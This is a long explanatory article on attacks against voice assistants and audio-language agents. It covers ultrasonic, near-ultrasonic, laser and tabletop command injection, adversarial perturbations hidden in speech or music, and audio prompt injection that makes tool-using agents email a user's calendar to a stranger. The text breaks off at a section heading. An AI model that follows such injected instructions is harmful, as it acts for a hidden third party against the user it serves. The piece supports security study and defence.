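# Voice Commands That Humans Cannot Hear: Attacks on AI Agents That Listen

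## How a sound reaches an agent, and what a person can hear of it

A voice agent is a system that takes spoken or recorded sound as input and can act through tools such as email, web search or payments. People talk to these agents on their phones, let them take notes in online meetings and hand them recordings to transcribe. The sound an agent receives can also include instructions from someone other than the user. For about a decade, security researchers have built such instructions so that a person nearby hears either nothing or something that does not resemble a command.

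A user might ask an agent to summarize a recording of a meeting that somebody altered before the user received it. The user plays the file and hears the meeting, perhaps with a little more echo than the room should have. The agent processes the same file but also takes in a command that the user can't hear, so it reads the user's calendar and emails the entries to a stranger. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, tested that combination of calendar and email on three models that can use tools, and it worked in most trials on each model.

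### The limits of hearing

Human hearing nominally runs from 20 Hz to 20 kHz, that is, from 20 to 20,000 vibrations a second. Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick (2001), in *The Audible Spectrum*, give this range and add that the upper limit in an average adult is often closer to 15–17 kHz. High frequencies go first as people age. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2021), in *Extended high-frequency audiometry in healthy adults with different age groups*, played pure tones to each ear of 162 healthy adults and recorded the share of ears that responded:

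| Tone | Age 21–30 | 31–40 | 41–50 | 51–60 | 61–70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 kHz | 100% | 100% | 93% | 82% | 74% |
| 14 kHz | 100% | 96% | 80% | 59% | 45% |
| 16 kHz | 100% | 64% | 39% | 31% | 16% |
| 18 kHz | 78% | 20% | 2% | 3% | 0% |
| 20 kHz | 52% | 8% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The groups were small (23 people in the youngest) and came from a single medical centre. The researchers also excluded anyone with ear disease or a history of loud noise exposure, so people in an ordinary office would probably hear less well than the participants. Nearly everyone over forty is unable to hear an 18 kHz tone that most people in their twenties can hear, so a claim that a signal is inaudible needs to specify who is listening.

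This loss affects speech much less, because most of speech lies below 8 kHz. *Extended high-frequency audiometry in older adults* covers 334 people aged 60 and over, and more than 93% of their ears responded at frequencies up to 11.25 kHz. That figure is a little high for the age group as a whole, because the researchers admitted only people who could hear at least three of the high test tones in one ear.

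Whether a person can hear a sound depends on its loudness as much as its pitch. The threshold of hearing is the weakest tone that a listener can detect in silence. It is measured in decibels (dB). Every increase of 10 dB means ten times the power, and 0 dB is close to the weakest 1 kHz tone that a healthy young person can hear. The University of Toledo's *Audiogram of humans (Homo sapiens)* combines two sets of measurements with a 1961 international standard and gives average thresholds of −8.5 dB at 4 kHz, 34 dB at 16 kHz, 71 dB at 18 kHz and more than 91 dB at 20 kHz. By these averages, a 30 dB tone is easy to hear at 4 kHz but slightly too weak to hear at 16 kHz. The highest audible frequency rises with volume, from 16.6 kHz at 40 dB to 18 kHz at 70 dB.

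These thresholds assume a silent room. In a noisier one, a louder sound can hide a quieter one close to it in pitch or time, an effect called masking. A scratching noise that a person can just hear at 10 dB in a quiet room may need to reach 26 dB when a vacuum cleaner is running. A strong tone at 1 kHz can hide a weaker one at 1.1 kHz, and masking extends further above the louder tone's pitch than below it. A loud sound can also hide a faint one that came about 20 milliseconds earlier, and it keeps hiding faint sounds for roughly 100 milliseconds after it stops. According to *Thalamic gating contributes to forward suppression in the auditory cortex*, listeners rarely show this after-effect once the two sounds are about 200 milliseconds apart.

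The MP3 format relies on masking. It stores parts of a recording less precisely when louder parts cover them, and few listeners notice the difference. An attacker can also use masking to hide added sounds that a computer still picks up.

### From the air to an action

*DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) traces the path of a sound through a voice-controlled device. A thin membrane inside the microphone flexes as the sound wave changes the air pressure, producing a small electrical signal. An amplifier strengthens the signal, a low-pass filter removes frequencies above the audible range, and a converter samples what remains, typically 44,100 times a second. Samples can represent frequencies only up to half the sampling rate, so nothing above about 22 kHz should survive.

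This chain should keep ultrasound out, but the microphone and amplifier come before the filter, and a small distortion in their circuits can turn ultrasound into a signal in the speech band, which the filter lets through. Attacks that use an ultrasonic carrier (a tone too high for humans to hear, whose strength varies to carry speech) rely on this distortion. The recording contains a voice even though the people in the room are exposed only to ultrasound.

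On many devices the software next waits for a wake word, and Zhang and colleagues describe phones that accept it only in the owner's voice. An agent that is already in a conversation or is processing an audio file doesn't wait for a wake word. Audio from a file also bypasses the microphone, amplifier and filter, so the attacker can't exploit distortion in those circuits, but the noise and echo of a real room can't degrade a finely computed change to the audio.

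How an agent processes sound depends on its design. In the older design, a speech recogniser turns the sound into text, and a language model chooses an action based on that text. An audio-language model takes the sound directly as input. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists three parts of such a model: an acoustic encoder that converts the signal into numerical features, a projector that converts those features into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model itself.

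Some audio-language models convert sound into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, some use continuous features, and some do both. Luo and colleagues argue that continuous features keep more of the speaker's tone but also give an attacker more to exploit. Experiments by Chen and colleagues support the second claim only when the token vocabulary is very small. Of the thirteen models they tested, the hardest to hijack had a vocabulary of 1,000 sound tokens. Models with more than 16,000 tokens were hijacked about as easily as those with continuous features.

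Developers can choose either arrangement today. OpenAI's guide *Voice agents* describes a single voice model, a chained pipeline, and a third option, GPT-Live, which keeps a conversation going while a separate backend does the reasoning. The first two designs can also behave alike. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared each audio-language model with a pipeline built around the same language model. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its pipeline, while Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently from its own.

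For a supervisor, the main difference between a pipeline and an audio-language model is that the pipeline has to produce a transcript. If the recogniser has turned a hidden signal into a command, the command appears in the transcript as plain text. An audio-language model can act on a sound without writing down how it interpreted it, even when its internal workings resemble a pipeline's.

Adversarial perturbations are small changes to an input, computed to make a model produce an output that the attacker chose. They lie within the ordinary range of sound, so they can pass through the microphone and filter and take effect at the recogniser or the encoder. A command in actual words, even if whispered, sped up or spoken in another language, can pass through every stage as normal speech. It takes effect in the language model, which cannot reliably distinguish material it should work on from instructions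 it should follow.

### Whose instruction it is

Audio prompt injection exploits that weakness. A third party places an instruction in sound, and the model follows it as if the user had given it. Prompt injection began with text, in web pages and emails that agents read on a user's behalf. Chen and colleagues consider the problem particularly pronounced in audio-language models because the user's request may also arrive as sound. One recording can contain both the user's question and the material it is about.

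A jailbreak differs from an injection in that the attacker is the user, who controls the whole input and wants the model to produce something its safety training forbids. Such a user has little reason to hide anything. The third party behind an injection controls only the audio, does not know what the user will ask, and has to keep the user from noticing. The resulting action may also look innocent, since agents are meant to do things like send emails and search the web. Chen and colleagues point out that a hijacked model can comply with its safety policy and still do harm. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore offers little protection against injection.

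The third party may be anyone who made the file or handled it before it reached the agent. The file could be a song, an online video, a voice message or a recorded conversation. Chen and colleagues include agents that fetch such material on their own from web pages and chat applications. The user of such an agent may never play the sound, in which case it hardly matters whether the instruction in it is audible.

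Assistants that take notes in online meetings process everyone's audio, so any participant can also send them an instruction through their own audio.

The attacker may also be near the device. Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who hides a small loudspeaker by the victim's desk or walks past carrying one. In *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker plays the instruction while the user is talking, so that the agent processes both together. This attacker has to cope with distance, imperfect timing and the user's louder voice, unlike an attacker who makes an audio file.

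Studies also differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. Chen and colleagues assume white-box access, so the attacker can inspect the target model's internal parameters. Their justification is that many companies publish their models or closely related ones. Liu and colleagues assume black-box access, in which the attacker knows nothing about the agent's internals and can only send it sound.

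### Inaudible, unnoticed, unintelligible

Papers on these attacks often call a signal "imperceptible" without saying in what sense. Liu and colleagues write that their instructions are "imperceptibly" added to the user's speech, but they classify only one of their three groups of attacks as inaudible. In the other two, a listener can hear the sound but either struggles to make it out or misinterprets it.

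A signal is inaudible if people cannot hear it at all, because its frequency is outside the range of human hearing or it is too weak to hear, whether in silence or under a masking sound. Zhang and colleagues applied this definition strictly, keeping their commands above 20 kHz and rejecting the band from 18 to 20 kHz because children can still hear it.

An unnoticed signal is one that a listener could hear but misses while attending to something else. For *Gorillas we have missed*, Dalton and Fraenkel recorded a lifelike scene in which two women and two men hold separate conversations while preparing for a party. Halfway through, another man walks across the room repeating "I'm a gorilla" for 19 seconds. Of the 20 people asked to follow the women's conversation, 14 failed to report the gorilla, though two of those had noticed an extra voice. Of the 20 asked to follow the men's, 18 reported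 it at once. When the researchers replayed the scene and asked people to listen for anything unusual, almost everyone heard it.

People can also miss sounds in music. *The unnoticed zoo* (Utz, Knauss and Carbon, 2022) describes an experiment in which Koreimann and colleagues inserted a 20-second electric guitar solo into a well-known orchestral piece. The solo escaped 57% of listeners who were counting drum beats and 19% of those who were simply listening. Someone busy talking to an agent is distracted in much the same way as the people counting beats.

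An unintelligible signal is one that people hear but do not understand as words. Several of the attacks that Liu and colleagues collected scramble speech until it resembles background noise. A command in a foreign language is also unintelligible to a listener who does not speak that language. The altered recording in the opening case is closer to an unintelligible signal than to a silent one, because Chen and colleagues shaped their changes to resemble the echo of a room.

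How much a careful listener can detect depends on the type of command. People cannot hear an inaudible command, however closely they listen. They may hear an unnoticed one if warned about it, as the replayed gorilla scene suggests. If the command is unintelligible, they may notice something odd in the recording on a second listen but still not understand the words.

### Signal-to-noise ratio

Many papers support the claim of imperceptibility with a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of a recording with the power of whatever the attacker added to it:

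SNR (in dB) = 10 × log₁₀ (power of the recording ÷ power of the addition)

At 10 dB the added sound has a tenth of the recording's power, at 20 dB a hundredth, and at 30 dB a thousandth. Chen and colleagues report averages of 29.3 dB for speech, 28.6 dB for other sounds and about 30 dB for music.

A sound added 30 dB below speech has only a thousandth of the speech's power, but a person could easily hear it on its own in a quiet room. Conversational speech reaches a listener at roughly 60 dB, so the added sound arrives at about 30 dB. At the frequencies where hearing is sharpest, that is more than 30 dB above the threshold of hearing. Only masking by the speech can hide the added sound, and masking fails wherever that sound is far from the speech in pitch or falls in a pause longer than a fraction of a second.

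The ratio is also an average over the whole clip. If an attacker packs the entire addition into one hundredth of the running time, the average stays at 30 dB, but during that burst the addition is only 10 dB below the usual level of the speech. The ratio can also overstate how audible an addition is, because it counts power at all frequencies equally. An ultrasonic signal stronger than the speech around it would have a ratio below 0 dB, even though no one present could hear it.

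The measured size of a change also depends on which recording the researchers treat as the original. Chen and colleagues compared their altered recordings with a copy to which they had already added echo, which they considered the fair comparison for changes that imitate echo. Their ratio therefore leaves out the echo, which a user who knew the original recording would be most likely to notice. They ran no listening test, and "imperceptible" in their title rests on computed measures of this kind.

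## Signals outside human hearing: physics and bench tests

An attacker who sends a voice command on an ultrasonic carrier doesn't have to mask it or wait for a distracted listener, because the audible voice signal forms only inside the microphone. Since 2017, researchers have measured how this happens, and from how far away the attack works, on phones, laptops, smart speakers and a car.

### How ultrasound becomes speech

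An ideal microphone would produce a voltage exactly proportional to the air pressure on its membrane, and an ideal amplifier would enlarge that voltage without changing its shape. Real ones come close for audible sound but distort ultrasound slightly. Engineers describe the distortion with a power series:

output = a·s + b·s² + c·s³ + …

Here s is the incoming sound and a is the ordinary amplification. The numbers b and c measure the distortion, which researchers call microphone nonlinearity. Roy, Hassanieh and Roy Choudhury (2017) found in *BackDoor* that third-order distortion barely rose above the background noise, so nearly all the distortion comes from the squared term.

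Squaring a sound creates frequencies that the sound itself did not contain. Suppose an attacker plays two equally strong tones, A at 25 kHz and B at 26 kHz, neither of which anyone can hear. Trigonometry gives:

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + cos(B − A) + cos(A + B) + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B

The original tones also pass through the first term of the series, so the circuit now holds these components:

| Component | Frequency | After the low-pass filter |
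|---|---|---|
| The original tones | 25 and 26 kHz | Gone |
| The doubled tones and their sum | 50, 51 and 52 kHz | Gone |
| The difference between the tones | 1 kHz | Still there |
| A constant | 0 | Makes no sound |

The recording therefore contains a 1 kHz tone, in the middle of the speech band, although nothing in the room vibrated at 1 kHz.

Two tones 1 kHz apart drift in and out of step a thousand times a second, so their combined strength rises and falls at that rate. The pressure swings equally far above and below normal, and in a circuit whose output is exactly proportional to its input, these swings average out to zero. Squaring the signal makes both swings positive, and the average then rises and falls with the tones' combined strength.

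To send a voice, an attacker varies the strength of a single ultrasonic tone in the pattern of the speech. If the speech is m and the strength of the tone is 1 + m, squaring leaves this below the filter's cutoff:

½(1 + m)² = ½ + m + ½m²

The constant term is silent, m is the speech, and ½m² is a distortion that stays small as long as m is small. Zhang and colleagues tested how much the process degrades speech by recording the word "Hey" twice on the same phone, once from an ordinary loudspeaker and once from ultrasound. On a standard measure of the difference between two voices, the ordinary recording scored 3.1 against the original and the ultrasonic one scored 7.6. They cite 8 as the usual limit for speech recognition, so the recovered voice was barely usable.

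The squared term also explains why these attacks need so much power. Doubling the sound pressure doubles the first term of the series but quadruples the second, so faint ultrasound leaves almost nothing in the speech band. Zhang and colleagues used a signal that measured 125 dB at 10 cm, about three million times the power of conversational speech. In open air, sound pressure halves whenever the distance doubles, so the recovered voice falls to a quarter of its strength, while an ordinary voice would fall to half.

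All of this depends on the membrane moving at ultrasonic frequencies. To check that it does, Roy and colleagues played a 60 kHz tone to a microphone circuit, tapped the signal before it reached the filter, and found the tone clearly present. They then played tones of 45 and 50 kHz to devices including smartphones, a smartwatch, a video camera, hearing aids and a laptop, and the expected 5 kHz tone stood out in every recording.

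### Why software cannot filter it out afterwards

The unwanted tone is already in the speech band when the signal reaches the low-pass filter, so the filter passes it and the converter samples it like any other sound. Software could remove everything at 1 kHz, but that would also remove part of the user's voice.

Software could instead look for ultrasound alongside the suspicious voice, but many devices remove it from their recordings. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sirens' Whisper*, recorded a signal just above most adults' hearing on two phones and a commercial microphone. One phone's recording kept the high frequencies, but the other two devices filtered them out, leaving only the recovered voice.

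A filter in front of the amplifier would work in principle, since it would stop the ultrasound before the distortion occurs. Ning, Wang and Tang (2025) explain in *MetaGuardian* that such a filter is hard to add to existing products because manufacturers build the microphone and amplifier into closed chips, the circuits vary between devices, and an external filter needs its own sensor and power supply.

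The command ends up in the device's recording as ordinary speech, so a supervisor or anyone else who plays the recording back can hear it, even if they were in the room and heard nothing at the time. The supervisor needs the device's own recording, because a second recorder elsewhere in the room might pick up a weaker voice or none.

### The first attacks on assistants

Roy and colleagues used the effect to transmit data to phones, at 4 kilobits a second from 1 m away, and to jam microphones. They did not send voice commands. Listeners and a speech recogniser decoded fewer than 15% of 2,000 words recorded within 3.5 m of the jammer. That distance is the jamming radius, though later papers sometimes give it as the range of a BackDoor "attack" on voice assistants.

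*DolphinAttack*, from the same year, did send commands. Zhang and colleagues tested 16 device models and seven recognisers, and counted a command as successful only if the recognised text matched it exactly. They carried out several attacks, including starting a video call from an iPhone, switching a phone to airplane mode and changing the destination in an Audi's navigation system. Every model accepted a full command except the iPhone 6 Plus, which responded only to its wake phrase, from 2 cm away.

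The attack's range varied widely by device. An iPhone 4s accepted commands from 175 cm and an Amazon Echo from 165 cm, but on ten of the sixteen models no full command worked from more than 40 cm away. The test conditions also favoured the attack. Every device except the car stood on a laboratory table with its microphone pointing straight at the loudspeaker. If a device had several microphones, the researchers aimed at the one that responded best.

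They also tested how well a phone is protected by accepting its wake phrase only in its owner's voice. They trained Siri on one synthetic voice and tried to wake it with 89 others, and 35 of them worked. Once Siri was awake, all 89 voices could give it a command, because Siri checked the speaker only at the wake phrase.

In *Inaudible Voice Commands*, Song and Mittal (2017) reached greater distances in a closed meeting room. They tested one command 50 times on each device. An Android phone 3 m away carried it out every time, and an Amazon Echo 2 m away did so 40 times. Song and Mittal attribute the Echo's shorter range to the plastic over its microphone.

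Attack range can vary for the same phone model. Song and Mittal woke a Nexus 5X from 2 m and made it open its camera, while Zhang and colleagues had earlier managed only 11 cm with the wake phrase. The two teams used different loudspeakers and signals, so a short range in one study is weak evidence that a device is safe.

When Song and Mittal raised the loudspeaker's power by a factor of about 2.6, the range on both devices grew to about 1.6 times what it had been. That is close to the square root of the increase in power, as expected if the ultrasound has to reach the microphone at a certain strength. At that rate, doubling the range would take about four times the power.

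### Louder signals and the leak at the loudspeaker

Loudspeakers distort ultrasound too, which limits how loudly an attacker can play a command. The loudspeaker's squared term turns part of the signal back into speech before it leaves the device, and people nearby can hear it. Roy and colleagues avoided this by dividing the signal between separate speakers. Each speaker carried too little of it to produce audible sound, and the parts combined only inside the microphone. Seven people listened to 100 of these sounds and heard none of them.

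In a second paper, *Inaudible Voice Commands*, Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018) applied the same idea to attacks on voice assistants. Their system, LipRead, splits the spectrum of the spoken command into slices and plays them from different speakers, so that the sound leaking from each is too weak to hear. It worked from up to 7.6 m away, a range limited by the amplifier's power. A later version of DolphinAttack reached 19.8 m with an iPhone X and 10 m with an iPhone SE.

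To reach these distances, LipRead used 61 speakers and the long-range DolphinAttack used 40, and both needed external power. Air also limits the range because it distorts very strong sound. The survey *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) listed distortion in the air and in loudspeakers as an open problem for extending the range.

In *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials*, Ning, He and colleagues (2025) made the hardware small enough to fit in a travel bag. An acoustic metamaterial is a solid object with internal features smaller than the sound's wavelength, which control how sound passes through it. Theirs blocks the audible sound that leaks from the speakers and concentrates the ultrasound into a narrow beam.

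They tested it on twelve phones and smart speakers with five different assistants. At 8.85 m, commands succeeded in 76% of attempts on average. Without the metamaterial, the same speakers had an average range of 2.72 m. Commands to an iPhone 14 Pro succeeded 90% of the time at 9.2 m, so recent phones are not necessarily harder to attack than 2017 models. Background noise made little difference until it reached 70–75 dB, about the level of city traffic, and even then the range fell by only about a metre.

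The researchers also asked 42 volunteers aged 8 to 30 to listen for leakage in a quiet room, a stricter test than one with older adults. A few heard faint or indistinct sounds within half a metre of the device, and nobody heard anything from farther away. The researchers concede that the air still produces some audible sound inside the beam, which is about 12 degrees wide, and the person holding the phone is the one most likely to be in it.

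### Through a table, and with light

Sound also travels through solids. SurfingAttack (2020) sends ultrasound along a tabletop to a phone lying on it. The transmitter can be hidden under the table, and objects on top do not block the signal as they would a beam in the air.

A solid plate distorts a command because it carries different frequencies at different speeds. By the usual approximation for thin plates, speed grows with the square root of frequency, so higher frequencies arrive first and the command spreads out in time. *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by estimating the distance to the phone and altering the command in advance, so that traveling through the plate roughly restores it.

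They compared SUAD with SurfingAttack on six phones. Half of all SUAD's activation results were above 89.8%, while SurfingAttack's median was no higher than 74%. Longer commands were harder for both, though SUAD's median stayed above 82.8%. The gap between the two was widest over longer distances, as these figures for the farthest point at which half of the commands still worked show:

| Tabletop | SUAD | SurfingAttack |
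|---|---|---|
| Wood | 158 cm | 110 cm |
| Glass | 145 cm | 95 cm |
| Plastic | 127 cm | 55 cm |
| Steel | 121 cm | 49 cm |
| Fibreboard (MDF) | 113 cm | 45 cm |

In a separate test of distance, both attacks succeeded every time at up to 55 cm. The thickness of the board mattered more. With the stronger of two signals, SUAD succeeded 84% of the time through a 10 mm wooden board but only about 33% through a 20 mm one. The researchers trained their system on recordings from the same kinds of table used in the tests, so an attacker would probably do worse with an unfamiliar kind.

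In Light Commands, Sugawara and colleagues used a laser instead of sound. They aimed it at a microphone and varied its brightness in the pattern of a spoken command. The microphone produced an electrical signal much as it would for sound, and the assistant acted on it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues give the attack's range as 110 m, far beyond that of any of the ultrasonic attacks, but note that it needs expensive equipment and a clear line of sight to the microphone. They also describe an attack that induces a voice signal magnetically through a wireless charger, but this attack works only within 5 cm.

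Light and magnetism make no sound in the room, so neither better hearing nor an ultrasonic detector would help a supervisor notice the command. The recogniser still receives the command as speech, so a recording of its input or a transcript would show it.

### From special equipment to ordinary loudspeakers

Most of the attacks so far need a loudspeaker built for ultrasound. NUIT (2023) moved the signal down to near-ultrasound, the band around the upper limit of hearing, which many ordinary loudspeakers can reproduce. If a device already in the room can play the sound, for example as part of a video, the attacker doesn't need to bring one.

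VRIFLE (2024) instead uses ultrasound to alter a command while the user is speaking. It adds an adversarial perturbation to the user's speech so that the recogniser transcribes a different command. Its designers simulated the distortion of the ultrasonic path when computing the perturbation, because that distortion would otherwise ruin a finely tuned change. Ning and colleagues list its range as 1.8 m with eight small speakers. The transcript would show the altered command, but the recorded audio might sound like the user's own speech with some interference.

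NUIT and the earlier attacks carried short commands such as "turn on airplane mode". An instruction to a language model may run to several sentences, and a few wrong words can spoil it. Ling and colleagues set out to build a channel clear enough to carry such instructions. They used ordinary loudspeakers, measured how a range of microphones and rooms distort near-ultrasound, and shaped the signal to cancel the average distortion.

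With background noise at 50 and 60 dB, including restaurant conversation and street traffic, 2% to 4% of the words were wrong. That error rate is surprisingly low for a channel that passes through a microphone's distortion.

Their other tests measured the channel indirectly. They sent 50 harmful requests and had another model score whether the target, Grok-4, complied. The non-refusal score runs from 0 (it never complied) to 1 (it always did). In the distance test, with an iPhone 14 Pro as the recorder, the score was 0.78 at 1 m and 0.76 at 4 m, a difference equivalent to one request out of 50. The score was 0.70 when the loudspeaker was at a right angle to the microphone instead of straight ahead.

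In a separate test of the three recording devices, the iPhone and the commercial microphone both scored 0.78, and a Redmi Note 12 scored 0.68. These scores also depend on how readily Grok-4 refuses, so 0.78 does not mean that 22% of the signals failed to arrive. Since the requests and the target stayed the same within each test, the small differences in score suggest that the channel held up well over distance and reasonably well across devices.

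These tests used the phone only as a microphone. The researchers sent its recording to an online transcription service and gave the text to the model. A phone's own assistant might process the sound differently, for instance by suppressing noise or waiting for a wake word.

The word "inaudible" in the paper's title also needs qualifying. The signal spans 17 to 22 kHz and measured about 70 dB at 1 m, so an average young listener could probably hear the part below about 18 kHz. Other sounds may help mask it, and the paper's 32 listeners could not reliably tell when it was playing. Even so, near-ultrasound is less certain to go unheard than true ultrasound, though it requires cheaper equipment.

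### Sound below hearing

In *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether sound between 5 and 20 Hz, too low for people to hear, can disrupt audio-language models. Many microphones pick up such low frequencies weakly, so a model can receive them directly in the recording, without relying on microphone nonlinearity.

The signal interferes with the model's understanding of everything else in the recording. Because it carries no command, an attacker could use it to make an agent fail but not to make it take a specific action, such as sending an email. The researchers built one waveform using a single model and added it unchanged to recordings for six models, including two commercial ones.

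The largest effect was on naming the emotion in a speaker's voice, where StepAudio2 Mini's accuracy fell 67 percentage points, from 75% to 8%. Random noise of the same overall energy lowered accuracy by 63 points, and recordings of everyday noise by 64, so the low frequencies were hardly more destructive than either kind of noise. But a person would notice the noise and could discount the agent's answers, whereas the paper's listeners rated the low-frequency recordings as nearly the same as clean ones.

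The 67-point drop is also an extreme case. On a broader set of questions about speech, music and other sounds, accuracy fell by an average of 13 points, which was not a statistically significant difference from the drop caused by random or recorded noise. Accuracy fell most on speech questions, by an average of 21.5 points.

On the emotion task, the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer fell from 82% with the clean recording to 2% with interference. The probability of the answer it chose fell only from 82% to 78%, so the model's confidence gave little warning that the answer was wrong.

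The researchers did all of this in simulation, adding the waveform to the audio files digitally at a strength they chose, and did not play it through a loudspeaker. They cite evidence that each physical step is possible. A rotary sound source has produced such frequencies strongly enough for instruments to detect them 3.8 km away, and smartphone microphones have recorded explosions at frequencies near 10 and 20 Hz. But ordinary phone and laptop speakers can barely produce these frequencies, and many microphones weaken them heavily. Whether enough of the signal would get through in a real room is still untested.

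### What an attacker would need

The ranges in these studies are hard to compare because they were measured differently. Zhang and colleagues recorded the greatest distance at which a device recognized a command word for word. Ning and colleagues and the SUAD researchers counted any distance at which at least half of the attempts succeeded. Ling and colleagues tested no farther than 4 m, where their attack still worked. An attacker who can try repeatedly may do better than the success rate for a single attempt suggests, although repetition also gives the owner more chances to notice.

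Obstacles matter more than distance for attacks through the air. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues put objects on a table between the transmitter and the phone, DolphinAttack's success rate fell as the objects got larger, even at 50 cm. Ning and colleagues say that walls, windows and curtains remain a serious obstacle for their beam. The beam worked between two buildings about 8.5 m apart, and a person walking back and forth across its path made little difference. It also reached phones carried by people walking outdoors, from 6.2 m on average if they held the phone in their hand, but from only 4.1 m if they walked briskly with it in a pocket.

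The attacker also has to get past the wake phrase. Ning and colleagues assume that the attacker has enough recordings to imitate the owner's voice, and the SUAD system needs only a few seconds of speech. Imitating a voice was difficult in 2017, but voice cloning has made it much easier.

An assistant that answers aloud or lights up its screen may reveal the attack, so nearly all of these studies assume that the owner is busy and the device is unattended. Ning and colleagues had their system turn the assistant's volume down first and restore it afterwards, and the full sequence succeeded in 47 of 50 trials. Listening for the assistant to acknowledge each command therefore protects an owner less than it seems to, though a log that the attacker cannot erase would still record what the device did.

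The targets were mostly consumer assistants with a fixed set of functions. *Sirens' Whisper* is the only one of these ultrasonic attacks that targeted language models, and it measured what the models wrote, not what an agent with access to email or payments would do. The distortion in the microphone does not depend on the software behind it, so there is little reason to expect newer agents to be immune. They may be more exposed, because they accept long, free-form instructions and can take many more kinds of action.

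Bench tests have established that sound people cannot hear can deliver a working command to an ordinary device. In these tests, researchers had already chosen the device, placed the transmitter and cleared the path between them, so the success rates don't show how often a real attacker would succeed.

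## Changes hidden inside audible sound: experiments on speech recognisers

People can hear an ultrasonic command when they play back the device's recording. An attacker can avoid this by using only audible sound, altered so that the recogniser transcribes text the attacker chose while a person who plays the recording hears a different sentence, some music or a burst of noise. Researchers have studied these attacks mainly by feeding audio files straight into a model.

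### The problem in general form

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, one for each sample. Call the list x, and call the text that a recogniser produces from it f(x). The attacker picks a target text t and looks for an adversarial perturbation d, a list of the same length as x, that meets two conditions:

f(x + d) = t

audibility of d ≤ a chosen limit

The first condition makes the attack targeted. An untargeted attack only has to make the transcript wrong, which is easier but usually less useful. Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Audio Adversarial Examples* that an attacker gains little when "sentence" is transcribed as "sentense".

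The second condition is harder to define because no formula predicts exactly what a person will hear. Researchers instead use an approximate measure, such as the peak loudness of d, and their results depend heavily on which measure they choose.

An attacker with white-box access can calculate how a slight change to each sample would move the output towards t, adjust the samples accordingly, and repeat. Developers train recognisers with much the same calculation, but they adjust the model's parameters instead of the recording.

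### Why models have such inputs

Training prepares a recogniser for natural speech, which makes up a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. At 16,000 samples a second, a five-second clip is a list of 80,000 numbers, and countless slight changes to that list never occur in real recordings. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, call the resulting weaknesses blind spots. The recogniser's network has so many parameters that the function it computes is very complex, and training leaves parts of that function unchecked.

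Goodfellow and colleagues, who worked on images, offered another explanation: many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Suppose that part of a model computes a score as a weighted sum of the samples:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If the attacker shifts every sample by a tiny amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the score rises by:

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

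Every term moves the score in the same direction, so the total grows in proportion to n, the number of samples. Random noise of the same size raises the score about as often as it lowers it, so its effect grows only with the square root of n. With 80,000 samples of equal weight, the chosen change moves the score about 280 times as far as random noise typically would. This is why a recogniser can work well in a noisy room and still fail on a much fainter change that an attacker has computed.

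Real recognisers are more complicated than a weighted sum. Carlini and Wagner found that a single step of this kind could make a recogniser mistranscribe a phrase, but producing a chosen phrase required recalculating the direction many times. They also found that random noise too faint to change the transcript of a normal recording destroyed the hidden text. The inputs that produce a chosen sentence therefore seem to lie in small pockets, which an attacker can find by calculation but is unlikely to hit by chance.

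### Commands that sound like noise

The first well-known attack of this kind exploited a difference between the parts of a sound that speech recognisers use and the parts that people use. A recogniser typically reduces each short slice of sound to a small set of features, chiefly its dominant frequencies, and ignores the rest. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) distorted spoken commands to keep those features and remove other cues that help people understand speech. They had only black-box access to Google's recogniser, so they submitted distorted commands and kept the ones it still recognised.

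They played the commands to two phones about 3 m away in a conference room, with recorded background noise, and asked online workers to transcribe the same sounds. The table gives the share of attempts in which each understood the command:

| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, distorted | People, normal | People, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
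| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The attack worked well on the wake phrase, which most people could no longer make out. It failed on the emergency call, which people understood slightly more often after the distortion than before, perhaps because the phrase is familiar. The workers could replay each sound and earned a bonus for a correct answer, so a phone's owner who heard a command once would probably do worse.

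These commands were at best unintelligible, and anyone in the room would have heard them, because they reached the phones at about 88 dB, far louder than conversation. In a second set of experiments, the researchers had white-box access to a recogniser and made commands that the people in their tests could not understand, though an owner might still hear the noise and wonder where it was coming from.

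### One sentence inside another

Carlini and Wagner altered existing recordings instead of synthesising new sounds. They had white-box access to their target, Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser that turns a waveform directly into characters. They took 100 recordings from a public collection and assigned ten wrong transcripts to each. DeepSpeech produced the assigned text, letter for letter, in all 1,000 cases.

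Carlini and Wagner measured audibility by comparing the loudest point of the added change, d, with the loudest point of the recording. On average, d was 31 dB quieter, so its peak was about one thirty-fifth of the recording's. In 95% of cases the difference was between 15 dB and 45 dB, and at 15 dB the peak of d is more than a sixth of the recording's. They called the changes nearly inaudible, though most participants in a later listening test reported noise in recordings made this way.

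The method also worked on clips of classical music, with a louder change that averaged 20 dB below the music. It could hide up to 50 characters a second, the most that DeepSpeech can output, so a short clip can hold a long instruction. Making DeepSpeech transcribe nothing when someone spoke took a quieter change than making it transcribe different words. A change more than 45 dB below the original was enough.

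Anyone who plays one of the altered speech recordings hears the original sentence, perhaps with some noise, but the transcript contains a different sentence that may look just as ordinary. A supervisor would have to compare the recording with the transcript to discover the attack.

### From a loudness limit to a masking threshold

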